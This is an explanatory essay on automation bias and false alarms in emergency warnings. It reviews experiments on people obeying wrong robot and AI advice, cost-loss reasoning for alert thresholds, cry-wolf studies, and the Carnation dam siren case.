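The Georgia Tech researchers suspected that the robot had become an "authority figure" under the pressure of the emergency. Several experiments outside emergencies also suggest that people treat robots as authorities. Wagner and colleagues describe one in which people threw books in the trash because a robot in the room told them to. In another, people carried out a robot's odd requests even after it had made errors.

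In one test, a robot asked people to let it into a locked dormitory. Groups let it in about 70 percent of the time, and individuals about 80 percent of the time when it posed as a food delivery robot. Of the fifteen people who identified it as a possible bomb threat, thirteen opened the door anyway. Those thirteen probably didn't seriously expect an explosion. They may have found it awkward to refuse, which an attacker could still exploit.

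But robots don't seem to have much authority of their own. The people who threw books away for a robot in the room would not do it for one on a video link, and the crowd in the simulated office had much more influence than the robot. Human guides have to compete with crowds too. *A Virtual Reality Exit Choice Experiment* (Lu, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) put 131 people through simulated fires in a metro station and found that fire wardens and other evacuees both influenced which exit people chose. The wardens' influence varied with how much authority people thought the wardens had.

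Another possibility is that people follow whichever cue looks most up to date. In *A Virtual Reality Experiment on Visual and Auditory Guidance for Egress* (2025), people escaping a tunnel fire received contradictory cues. They relied most on spoken instructions, then on traffic cones and "DO NOT ENTER" signs, and often disregarded the exit signs. Following the most current cue is sensible, because an exit sign put up years ago can't show where today's fire is. But a phone alert, or a robot that appears in a corridor when the alarm sounds, looks current whether or not the system behind it has accurate information about the situation.

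Designers of evacuation robots therefore have two conflicting goals. Wagner's design principles include being authoritative, since a robot can't save people who don't follow it. Penn State's *CAREER*, a project that runs until May 2027, aims both to stop people from trusting robots too much in emergencies and to develop ways for robots to assert authority. Anything that makes a robot more commanding will presumably be just as effective when the robot is wrong, unless the robot can detect that it is wrong.

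### Errors of commission and omission

Psychologists found the same problem in aircraft cockpits more than twenty years before the Georgia Tech experiment. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a simulated engine fire that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues ran in 1992, in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that wasn't burning. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of pilots who used a traditional checklist. This is better evidence of people obeying a machine that is wrong than the robot experiment, because the checklist was plainly wrong, the cockpit instruments contradicted it, and the comparison group shows how often pilots make that mistake without the automated checklist.

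Mosier, Linda Skitka and others later distinguished two kinds of error. An error of commission is a form of wrongful compliance in which a person acts on an incorrect automated cue despite available information that contradicts it, as the pilots did when they shut down the good engine. An error of omission comes from reliance. The person fails to act because the system has not prompted them, although other information shows that they should. For example, a pilot may let the aircraft drift from its planned altitude because no warning has sounded, even though the altimeter shows the drift.

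They explained both errors as a way of saving effort, since relying on a cue that is usually right spares people the work of checking every instrument. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that believing computers are superior was only weakly related to errors of commission. In an earlier study, where all the relevant information was easy to see, the same belief strongly predicted who would follow a computer that contradicted that information. So people may follow a wrong cue mainly to save effort when checking is hard, and mainly because they trust the machine when checking is easy.

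Experience doesn't reliably protect people. In 1998, Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones, perhaps because years of using dependable equipment had led them to assume that all was well when no alert sounded.

### Not looking, and following anyway

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias by how people treat contrary evidence. In the weak form, people follow a cue, or its absence, without checking easily available evidence. In the strong form, they have seen the evidence and follow the cue anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as closer to negligence and the strong form as deferring to the machine's judgement over one's own.

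In one experiment, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with the help of software. When the software gave wrong advice in simple cases, errors of omission rose by 33.3 percent and errors of commission by 65.8 percent, compared with prescribing without it. This was partly because students looked at less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. They made some estimates on their own and 560 with an AI's help. In 67 cases they replaced their own assessment with a contradictory one from the AI. That improved the answer 29 times, but 38 times an expert gave up a correct assessment for a wrong one.

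Those 38 cases are about 7 percent of the 560 assisted estimates. The rate when the AI was wrong must have been higher, because the 560 include cases in which it was right and couldn't have misled anyone. Half the conditions put the experts under time pressure. This did not make them give in to wrong advice more often, but their estimates deteriorated much more when they did.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system can actually do, however unsure of themselves its users are. This is their answer to the objection that giving way to the AI could have been rational, rather than biased, if these experts doubted their own estimates and the AI had a good record. They also cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in which players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger. Among those who had judged the stranger very unlikely to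 cooperate, 6 percent cooperated without advice and 44 percent did so when advice with an AI label recommended it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

The objection is stronger for urgent instructions than for pathology. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people and checking it would take unreasonably long. They also don't count an error as bias if the person could not practically have obtained the contrary evidence. Someone warned eight seconds before an earthquake has no time to check anything, so better habits among the public can't do much about errors in the fastest alerts. An operator with instruments and a minute to spare has some chance of catching an error.

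### When the adviser is an AI

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants in total. The largest group of studies was medical, and two of these show how much a machine's wrong answer can lower the performance of skilled professionals.

| Who was judging | Accuracy otherwise | Accuracy when the machine was wrong |
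|---|---|---|
| Cardiology fellows reading heart traces | 85% | 42% |
| Other physicians reading heart traces | 86% | 27% |
| Very experienced radiologists reading mammograms | 82% | 46% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81% | 25% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |

These experiments were small, with 30 physicians in one and 27 radiologists in the other, but the drops in performance are too large and consistent to dismiss. Experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. More experienced radiologists made fewer errors of commission, but no fewer errors of omission. Separate experiments on spotting objects in images also found that people had more trouble noticing what an AI had missed than recognizing its false alarms.

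People can express doubts about an AI and still follow it. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians, and told some of them that it came from an AI. The radiologists rated the AI's advice as lower in quality but still relied on it. Romeo and Conti add that such advice showed no uncertainty, which probably made it more convincing to the less expert physicians. Surveys that ask people whether they would trust an AI's evacuation order may therefore be a poor guide to what they would do if they received one.

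Trust matters, but it leaves much of people's reliance on machines unexplained. In an experiment with 223 dermatologists, trust accounted for at most 24.1 percent of the variation in how much they relied on the AI, whether or not relying on it was appropriate (Küper et al., 2025). Duan and colleagues (2024) found that people carry trust from one AI system over to the next, which they don't normally do with other people. A good experience with a navigation app might thus lead people to trust an evacuation app from a different company.

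Cao and colleagues (2023) found that people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide after seeing it. Those who had longer to look at the problem beforehand were more inclined to trust their own judgement. The effect was weaker in a spatial reasoning task than in one that involved estimating a count. Both this experiment and the one with pathologists suggest that short deadlines make wrong advice more harmful, but the participants in both worked at desks, under far less stress than people in a fire.

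Three studies in the review found no automation bias. In one, 124 police officers assessed burglaries, robberies and stabbings with advice from an AI. Participants in all three studies mostly accepted advice that matched what they already thought. Romeo and Conti think these studies may have missed people who follow an AI despite saying they are reluctant to. The results still suggest that people follow a wrong instruction mainly when the circumstances make it believable. For example, a false evacuation order would probably persuade far more people on a smoky day than on a clear one.

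AI systems have improved a great deal since most of these experiments, so wrong advice should have become rarer. But as Romeo and Conti note, people trust a more accurate system more, and so check it less. A system that errs once in a thousand cases may cause less harm overall than one that errs once in ten, but people are less likely to catch each error.

### Remedies for the receiver

Explaining an instruction is the most obvious remedy, but it can backfire. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) again used the simulated office, with a robot that had made a mistake and a crowd running the other way, but this time varied what the robot told people.

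| The robot's message | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| None (from the earlier experiment) | 12% |
| An invitation to follow | 22% |
| An invitation to follow "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, but "an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, but because it knew the closest exit | 44% |

The gains in compliance from the invitation alone and from "because I am a robot" could be due to chance, but those from the last two messages are too large for that. The most persuasive message gave people a good reason to comply, but the reason was false because the simulation placed both exits at the same distance.

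A much longer explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and added about seven seconds to evacuations that otherwise took around half a minute.

The results for explanations in Romeo and Conti's review are also mostly discouraging. Heatmaps showing radiologists where an AI had found something improved their accuracy only when the AI was right, and led to over-diagnosis when it was wrong. Complicated explanations overloaded people, and very simple ones misled them the most. But one experiment, on 731 people solving mazes, found that explanations could reduce over-reliance under some conditions, apparently when they made the AI's answer easier to check. An alert might be easier to check if it named something the receiver can see, such as smoke over a particular ridge.

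Telling people that a system can fail seems to help more than telling them that they are responsible. In an experiment on 93 people choosing job candidates, those told about possible errors in the AI checked its recommendations more thoroughly, while stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. Romeo and Conti find no empirical support for accountability as a remedy, though earlier reviewers had recommended it. Making people liable for the result does not give them the time or the means to check an instruction.

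Training in the task itself has better support. Among 210 nurses and physicians who assessed wounds with an AI's help, those with specific training in wound care were less likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Knowledge of AI had a less straightforward effect in an experiment with 9,000 people who had to identify aircraft. Those with the least knowledge tended to reject the AI's advice, those with a moderate amount relied on it too much, and those with the most struck the best balance. A short course on AI could therefore conceivably leave emergency staff worse off than no course.

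Another common proposal is to display how confident the system is. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this, along with simple explanations, on 199 people who were choosing substitute ingredients for meals. People relied on wrong advice less than with either of these when the design forced them to think before accepting the AI's answer, for example by making them wait for it or decide for themselves first. However, they trusted and liked these designs less. Displaying confidence also can't help when the system shows high confidence in a wrong answer.

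Robinette and colleagues concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". But a machine can only indicate faults it can detect, and ShakeAlert evidently did not detect its fault before it sent the false earthquake alert.

Forcing people to think also uses up the time they have to act. A radiologist can write down her own reading before seeing the AI's, but someone in a burning building can't reasonably draw up their own evacuation plan. They would have to prepare beforehand, for example by finding the exits when they check into a hotel. For the same reason, a control room could have its operators write down in advance which instrument readings would make them reject an automated instruction.

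### Why people hesitate over some instructions and follow others

The fire bell that passengers ignored in Newcastle signalled only that something might be wrong. At Georgia Tech, the smoke and the alarm had already given the volunteers a reason to leave, and they had no reason to stay in the conference room. The robot only had to show them which way to go. People seem slow to accept that they need to act, but quick to accept a direction once they have decided to move. Wagner notes that some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation of the World Trade Center began in 1993.

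The volunteers were also alone with the robot. In the simulated office, 75 percent of people followed a robot with a clean record, but only 45 percent did when a crowd went the other way. Families in Hawaii talked over the missile alert before deciding what to do. Being with others slows people down and gives them more chances to reject a wrong instruction. It doesn't guarantee a better decision, since the simulated crowd's exit was no closer than the robot's. A person who gets an instruction by phone or headset, at night or at a solitary workstation, has nobody to discuss it with or follow instead.

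Much of the remaining difference comes from whether people checked a second source. People in Hawaii could look online, the volunteers at Georgia Tech had an exit sign, and the pilots had their instruments, but only the people in Hawaii went looking. Their alert left most of their questions unanswered, and they had several minutes to look for answers. The robot and the checklist each gave a complete answer that called for immediate action, which left little reason for milling.

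Training can make people more or less likely to follow a machine that is wrong. Pilots know how to read an engine gauge, which most airline passengers don't, but they have also learned to carry out checklists promptly. If an automated checklist contains a mistake, they may follow it out of habit. Members of the public have no such habit, and someone who receives an evacuation order for the first time may spend longer wondering whether it applies to them.

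People also weigh how much trouble it is to comply. Leaving home in a wildfire means packing, collecting children and perhaps sitting in traffic, which gives people reasons to hesitate. Following a robot down a corridor takes half a minute. But an instruction that takes little effort can still be dangerous, such as one to shut down an engine or open a locked door. Hesitation offers the least protection against instructions like these, which are easy to carry out and hard to undo.

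## How often an alert may be wrong

Someone with eight seconds to get under a table can't check the alert first. Whether it makes sense to obey depends on how often such alerts are right, which the system's builders largely determined when they chose its threshold. When the danger is rare, even a very accurate system will send mostly false alerts.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

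Suppose a system checks for a danger once an hour, and the danger is present in one hour out of 10,000. The system detects 99 percent of real events and sends a false alert in one out of every 1,000 hours without danger. Over a million hours, it will correctly detect about 99 of about 100 real events. The other 999,900 hours will produce about 1,000 false alerts. So about 99 of 1,099 alerts, or 9 percent, will be true.

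The false alarm ratio, the share of issued alerts that no real event follows, is therefore 91 percent. This ratio can easily be confused with the chance of a false alert in any one quiet hour, which is only 0.1 percent. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.1 percent figure, although buyers will mostly notice that 91 percent of the alerts they receive are false.

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an event in the light of new evidence, covers any system of this kind:

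chance that an alert is true = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (how often the danger is present), d is the share of real events the system detects, and f is the chance of a false alert when there is no danger. Changing one number at a time shows which ones matter.

| System | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|
| As described above | 9% |
| Detects every real event | 9% |
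| Sends a tenth as many false alerts | 50% |
| Same system, but the danger is present in one hour in 100 | 91% |

Detecting every event would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct, because the system already misses only one event in 100. Reducing false alerts would raise it a great deal, and so would using the system where the danger is more common. For example, an alert from a smoke-spotting camera is more likely to be correct on a hot, windy day than on a wet one.

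Real warnings have the same problem to varying degrees. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, report that 74 percent of US tornado warnings over the preceding five years were false alarms. That is better than 91 percent, probably because forecasters consider a warning only when a dangerous storm has already formed, so the base rate is much higher than on an ordinary afternoon. Collisions are rare too, and Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, report that only a small proportion of collision warnings in cars precede a near-collision. Designers who want a longer lead time often have to accept more false alarms. Song and Wolfe say this would probably happen if cars warned drivers earlier, since the system would have to predict more and observe less.

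### When a doubtful alert is worth obeying

An alert that is probably false may still be worth obeying. Forecasters work this out with the cost–loss rule. Let p be the chance that the event is real, L the loss that acting would prevent, and C the cost of acting, including any danger in the action. Someone who acts incurs C whether or not the event is real, while someone who does nothing loses p × L on average. Acting is better if p × L is greater than C, that is, if p is greater than C/L.

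This example assumes that the burden of dropping under a table is a thousandth of the harm it would prevent in a real earthquake, and that the burden of evacuating a city is a fifth of the harm it would prevent. An alert with a 9 percent chance of being true is right about one time in 11. The table below uses the burden of acting once as its unit.

| | Dropping under a table | Evacuating a city |
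|---|---|---|
| C/L | 1/1,000 | 1/5 |
| Lowest chance of a real event that justifies acting | 0.1% | 20% |
| Cost of obeying 11 alerts | 11 | 11 |
| Loss avoided in the one real event | 1,000 | 5 |

The same alert easily justifies getting under the table but not evacuating the city. For evacuation to be worthwhile, false alerts would have to fall from one in 1,000 quiet hours to about one in 2,500. If the lead time allowed it, someone could instead look for more evidence before ordering people out.

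L includes only the harm that acting would prevent. An eruption will bury the same fields whether or not people leave, so L excludes the damage to the fields. The rule also adds up costs and losses without regard to who bears them. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, point out that closing Whakaari, a volcanic island in New Zealand, mainly costs tour operators and their customers money, while a missed eruption kills visitors and guides. People who lose income at every false alarm may reasonably want a higher threshold than people who could die in an eruption.

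*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's shepherd. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, responding to his cry costs $60. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs the village $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, and as many as 90 percent of his cries could then be false. The villagers gave up after two or three false alarms, which on these figures was too soon, at least if he was doing his best.

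Ardid and colleagues found a similar tolerance for false alarms with a machine-learning model that uses seismic data to forecast eruptions within the next 48 hours. In 2014, an eruption of Ontake, a Japanese volcano popular with hikers, killed 63 people. If the model had been running and officials had closed the mountain each time it crossed the threshold, losses would have been about 90 percent lower. The model would also have raised 40 false alarms, but closing a few trails does much less harm than an eruption that kills 63 people.

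This result is encouraging, but it comes from one eruption at Ontake, and the researchers could choose the threshold with hindsight. They also assumed that hikers and officials would respond to the forty-first alert as readily as to the first.

### What a false alarm costs later

The cost–loss rule treats each alert as if it were the only one. If false alarms make people less likely to obey the next alert, the rule leaves out part of the harm they do.

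In the earthquake example, about ten false alerts occur between one real earthquake and the next. If each lowers compliance by ten percentage points and nothing restores it, nobody will get under a table when the real earthquake arrives. Alerts in this system are worth sending only if each false one lowers compliance by less than roughly ten points. So even when an action takes almost no effort, the issuer may need to hold back doubtful alerts.

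Roulston and Smith developed a fuller version for weather forecasts. They assume the forecaster warns whenever the chance of an event exceeds some threshold, and that people comply more when the threshold is higher, because fewer of the warnings are then false. In their model, the share of people who comply is the threshold raised to the power λ, where λ measures how intolerant people are of false alarms. If λ is zero, everyone always complies and the ordinary rule holds.

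If an action costs a hundredth of the loss it prevents, the ordinary rule is to warn at a 1 percent chance. But even if the public is only mildly intolerant of false alarms, with λ at 0.2, the formula gives a compliance rate of only about 40 percent at that threshold. Raising the threshold to 30 percent increases compliance to about 79 percent. Roulston and Smith found that 30 percent is close to the best threshold in this case if confident forecasts are fairly common, and that it cuts the average cost by more than half. The drawback is that the forecaster gives no warning of a danger with a 20 percent chance of happening.

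Raising the threshold doesn't always help this much. Roulston and Smith estimate that it saves less than 5 percent when people are very intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts are rare, because people respond only to near-certain warnings and hardly ever get one. They also note that the UK Met Office was using a 60 percent threshold for its early warnings of severe weather. Poor compliance could justify that threshold, which looks far too high under the ordinary rule.

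The weak point is λ, which nobody had measured. Roulston and Smith say that the relationship between threshold and compliance is poorly understood and may shift with recent false alarms and with what the neighbours do. An issuer who raises a threshold to protect the public's belief accepts more missed events now in return for better compliance later. If false alarms don't make people stop listening, the higher threshold means more missed events without improving compliance.

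### Whether people stop listening

The researcher Shlomo Breznitz introduced the idea of a cry-wolf effect to psychology. In experiments he described in 1984, he threatened volunteers with painful shocks and then cancelled them. According to the science magazine Nautilus, every false alarm made the next threat less credible. Research on actual disasters mostly failed to find the effect. Trainor and colleagues list studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes in which earlier false alarms made little or no difference to what people did.

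Tornadoes then produced the best-known evidence on the other side. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004, using a statistical model to allow for other differences between them. Where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, the expected number of deaths was 12 to 29 percent higher and the expected number of injuries was 14 to 32 percent higher. (A standard deviation measures how much the ratio typically varies from place to place.)

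They also estimated that fewer false alarms and longer lead times save about the same number of people. This suggests that the US National Weather Service would need better forecasts to reduce casualties, because moving its warning threshold in either direction wouldn't help.

Death counts measure what warnings are meant to prevent, and they don't rely on survey respondents' memories. But Simmons and Sutter used casualties to infer whether people ignored warnings, without observing it directly. Places with high false alarm ratios may also differ in ways their model didn't fully capture, such as how well people can see a storm coming.

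Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 households in 17 US counties within weeks of a tornado or a tornado warning and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher official false alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. From the coefficients they report, a false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18 percent lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39 percent lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

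People's impressions of how often false alarms occurred did not predict what they did. Nearly 65 percent rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at one or two on a scale of ten, although the official ratio was above 50 percent in most places. False alarms that people hadn't noticed seem unlikely to have put them off. Perhaps people learn from experience without keeping count. Or the ratio may reflect some other difference between the counties. The study included only one county for each of 17 events, so any such difference, including how menacing each storm looked, could produce the same pattern. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result, and only 11 percent of the households they tried to reach took part.

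*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, found no such pattern among 4,162 people surveyed in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were more common were more likely to protect themselves, possibly because anxious people pay more attention to false alarms and also shelter more often.

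The study's size is a strength, but it covers one region, where false alarm ratios may vary less than they do across the country, which would make a real effect harder to detect. It also relies on self-reports, and people who say they shelter may do so less often than they think.

The official ratio may not match the public's own sense of how often warnings are false, which is a problem for all three studies. The Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force, but it doesn't tell the public afterwards which warnings were false. A family that hears hail and reads the next day about a tornado in the next county may well think the warning was right. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41 percent described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, 35 percent described a warning issued without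 good reason, and a few said there was no such thing. So we may learn little from tornado research about alarms that everybody knows were false, such as Hawaii's missile alert. Even that alert had mixed effects. One survey respondent told researchers he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, according to Nautilus, while others said they would be readier next time.

### What experiments add

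In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had volunteers decide whether to salt a town's roads on a series of simulated nights. The volunteers saw a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid, and paid a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and it froze. The researchers set each group's false alarm rate, so differences between places can't explain the results. Groups whose aid had a very high or very low false alarm rate made worse decisions. The low rate presumably hurt decisions because an aid that seldom gives false alarms also misses some freezes. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference to compliance or decision quality. An agency that lowers its false alarm ratio by a few points may therefore see little change in what the public does.

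Driving simulator studies come closer to testing urgent instructions, because people have to act within seconds. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz (2023) put 110 drivers on a simulated motorway. Some received in-car alerts 15 seconds before an ambulance or police car was due to overtake them. After a false alert, no vehicle came. By the third alert, drivers who had received only true ones took an average of 14.24 seconds to move over, compared with 18.25 seconds for those who had received at least one false alert. Two false alerts did not delay drivers significantly more than one.

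Some of the four-second difference may be due to lack of practice, though. Drivers who received false alerts had also met fewer emergency vehicles, and everyone got faster with practice, including drivers who received no alerts.

*Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 80 drivers, largely avoids the problem. Everyone received two true alerts and one false one, and only the order of the first two differed. Drivers who had already had a false alert delayed the first real emergency vehicle they met by an average of 8.45 seconds, compared with 1.58 seconds for drivers who had had no earlier alert. Neither group had practised, so the false alert is the most likely cause.

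By the third alert, each group had received one true and one false alert, and their times no longer differed much (3.95 and 3.6 seconds). One correct alert seems to have undone most of the harm from a false one. This is useful for alerts in cars, where a driver may encounter another ambulance within weeks. It is much less useful for dam or missile warnings, because those events are so rare that a correct alert may never come to restore people's trust.

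A warning system that gives false alarms can still be better than none. Song and Wolfe cite simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with warnings than without them, even though more than a fifth of the warnings were false. Drivers can see the road, so even a warning they doubt gives them a reason to look. People who can't see the danger, such as a family asleep a mile from a wildfire, have less information for judging whether an alert is real.

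The experiments show fairly clearly that false alarms can reduce or slow compliance. But they don't measure how much a single false alarm reduces compliance when the next alert comes months or years later, which the earthquake calculation requires. The tornado studies cover longer periods, but their results conflict on whether there is any effect. An issuer therefore has to use a rough guess for how much lost belief reduces compliance, and keep records of how people respond to improve that guess. A large number of alerts may also wear people down, even if all of them are true.

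### What false alarms do to trust in silence

In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, the psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is treating silence as a sign of safety. Participants in the experiment judged what they saw with help from a warning signal. They partly adjusted to its accuracy, but kept responding to worthless warnings until the end. In Meyer's account, which *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* summarises, false alarms mainly reduce compliance because they make an alert weaker evidence of danger, while misses mainly reduce reliance because they make silence weaker evidence of safety.

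The hourly system's alerts are true only 9 percent of the time, but it misses just one event in a million hours. A sensible user would therefore doubt its alerts but trust its silence almost completely, as long as the system was working.

Designers often prefer false alarms to misses. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this the fail-safe approach, in which designers set the threshold so low that the system reacts to the slightest deviation from normal. Meyer's division implies that this sacrifices some compliance but protects reliance, though later results suggest the division isn't exact. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) found that misses had little effect on compliance, but false alarms lowered reliance as well as compliance. People who hear an alarm go off for no reason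 may decide that the machine is broken and so distrust its silence too.

Relying less on forecasts is not always harmful. In an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, described in Nautilus, people spent points on protection against extreme seasons. Those whose forecasts were prone to false alarms bought less protection than people with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts tended to miss bad seasons no longer believed the reassuring ones, so they bought more protection whether or not there was a warning, and were covered when a bad season came. Constant precaution is reasonable for some hazards. People can keep the car fuelled throughout the fire season, for example, but they can't shelter from earthquakes all year.

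### Eight false sirens in Carnation

Carnation, a farming town of about 2,000 people in Washington state, lies downstream of a dam owned by the City of Seattle. On 28 July 2020, sirens went off across the town and a loudspeaker message falsely announced that the dam had failed and told everyone to evacuate. The City of Seattle's *Independent Review of the Tolt Early Warning System and Dam Safety* (2025) describes clogged roads and town officials who couldn't find out whether the message was true. The operators couldn't turn the sirens off once they knew the alarm was false, and it went on for 38 minutes.

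The alarm was the first of eight false ones in four years, according to Nautilus. Collienne Becker, who had stood in her driveway during it expecting to drown, told the magazine that if the siren sounded again she would panic but wait to find out whether it was real. After each alarm, the mayor, Jim Ribail, drove up to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming.

This is probably a cry-wolf effect, but nobody counted how many people left after each alarm, and some may have stayed because they quickly learned the alarm was false. Everyone who stayed home also turned out to be right. The alarms did make some people better prepared. The director of the town's senior centre said her staff now understood the evacuation procedure better.

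The residents' doubts were well founded. The review puts the chance of the dam failing at 1 in 10,000 in any given year. With two false alarms a year, someone who heard the siren and knew nothing else should have put the chance of a real failure at about 1 in 20,000. Ardid and colleagues cite a US figure of $12.5 million for preventing one death, and a 1 in 20,000 share of that is $625, so driving up a hill is still worth it for someone who would certainly drown if the dam failed and they stayed.

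But for people in Carnation, checking whether the alarm was real was a better option than fleeing or ignoring the siren. A flood from the dam would take at least an hour and a half to reach the town, so most of them would lose little by spending ten minutes on checking. Waiting may well be right in the town, although Becker thought it was "probably not the right decision". It is riskier for households further upstream, where the water would arrive sooner and mobile coverage is poor.

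Seattle could not have fixed the problem by raising a threshold. The review found that the equipment for detecting a failure at the dam had worked well. The causes of the false alarms included computer problems, water getting into equipment, a short circuit, an unreadable display panel and human error. KUOW's *Multiple false alarms warning of a dam failure* reports that after the last one, in March 2024, the utility said a contractor's employee had failed to switch off communications with the sirens while working on them remotely. Unlike false alarms caused by a low threshold, these did not come with any added protection against misses.

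Two days after that alarm, the federal regulator wrote that the frequent tests and false alarms had "clearly become detrimental instead of beneficial to public safety". The sirens stayed off for more than a year. The reviewers recommended either removing or simplifying them. If they were removed, phone alerts and other channels would probably give enough warning. If they were simplified, a person would have to set them off, they would carry no spoken message, and residents would learn to treat the sound as a reason to check official sources rather than an order to leave at once.

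The last of these changes fits the cost–loss rule well. Looking at a phone takes almost no effort, so even a very doubtful siren can justify it, whereas evacuating needs much stronger evidence. The approach depends on people having a reliable source to check. In July 2020 there wasn't one, and Becker heard about a Facebook post from a stranger in a car.

The reviewers thought that decades of depending on Seattle's sirens, besides exposing Carnation to false alarms, might have left it less ready to manage an evacuation. The town still had no detailed evacuation plan, and repairing the sirens could lead it to depend on them again.

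Seattle turned the sirens back on in November 2025 and now tests them aloud only once a year, according to Snoqualmie Valley Record's *Old Tolt Dam Early Warning System taken out of Carnation* (2026). In an emergency, the utility would also notify the county and other agencies, which would send phone alerts and calls, according to Seattle Public Utilities' *Tolt Dam Early Warning System*. Residents who heard the siren but received no alert or call would therefore have some reason to suspect another fault.

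### Telling people the odds

An alert that only tells people to act leaves out how likely the danger is. Roulston and Smith argue that a forecaster who issues one implicitly assumes how burdensome it is for people to act and how many false alarms they will tolerate. Stating the probability lets people decide for themselves. A farmer with 200 cattle to move and a couple with a packed car might sensibly make different choices given the same 15 percent chance of danger.

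Good experimental evidence supports this. In the road-salting experiment, adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance and the quality of decisions, but a small cut in false alarms did not. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite earlier studies in which figures for the risk led to better decisions than a best-guess forecast alone, though still not the best possible. They note that people have a limited ability to process information, including numerical risks.

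*The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* (Qin, Joslyn and colleagues, 2024) compared the usual US tornado warning, which shows only the area at risk, with versions that also showed the likelihood of a tornado. People understood and trusted the versions with probabilities more, although colour-coding caused some misunderstandings. When the warning covered everywhere with at least a 10 percent chance, people who saw probabilities made better decisions about sheltering where the chance was high and worse ones where it was low, and the two effects cancelled out. When the warning covered only places with at least about a 30 percent chance, showing probabilities improved decisions overall.

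So printing "9 percent" on an earthquake alert might do harm. Some people would take it as a reason to stay in their chairs, although getting under the table is clearly worthwhile at 9 percent. Reading it would also take up some of their eight seconds. It would make more sense to tell people in advance, for example during a drill, that most of these alerts will be false and that it is still worth dropping every time. Nobody seems to have tested whether people would keep complying after hearing that.

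A low probability is more useful when people have hours to act. People with experience of tornadoes told Qin and colleagues that they wouldn't shelter at a 10 percent chance but would look for information and pass it on. Ardid and colleagues similarly suggest presenting volcano alerts as signs of raised risk, like fire-danger ratings, which encourage caution without implying that a fire is about to start. Such an alert doesn't look false when no eruption follows.

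A stated probability also has to be accurate, which is very hard to check for rare events. The hourly system would encounter a real event about once every 14 months, so it would take many years to find out whether 9 percent of its alerts were correct or only 4 percent. For a dam that should fail once in 10,000 years, the record will never be long enough to check the probability, and users have to trust the engineers' model.

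### Explaining a false alarm afterwards

The other common remedy is to explain a false alarm promptly. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note from University College London, Mackie (2023) advises that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond to the next warning as readily as before. She adds that repeated false alarms affect people differently from a single one, and that warnings for hazards with a high false alarm ratio prompt less action over time.

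Telling people whether past alerts were right may help them trust a sound system as much as they should, but it may not stop them from relying on a poor one. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, 80 students sorted good products from faulty ones with help from an automated aid. One version of the aid was more accurate than the students and the other was less accurate. Students who learned after each decision whether they had been right made better use of the more accurate aid than those who didn't, but the feedback did not stop students from relying on the less accurate one.

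Trainor and colleagues found no official or informal way for the public to learn that a tornado warning had been false, or why. More than a third of the people they interviewed thought of false alarms as warnings without good cause, and a few talked of being lied to. A short message the next morning could tell residents that radar had shown a rotating storm that never produced a tornado. Some might then see the warning as a reasonable precaution.

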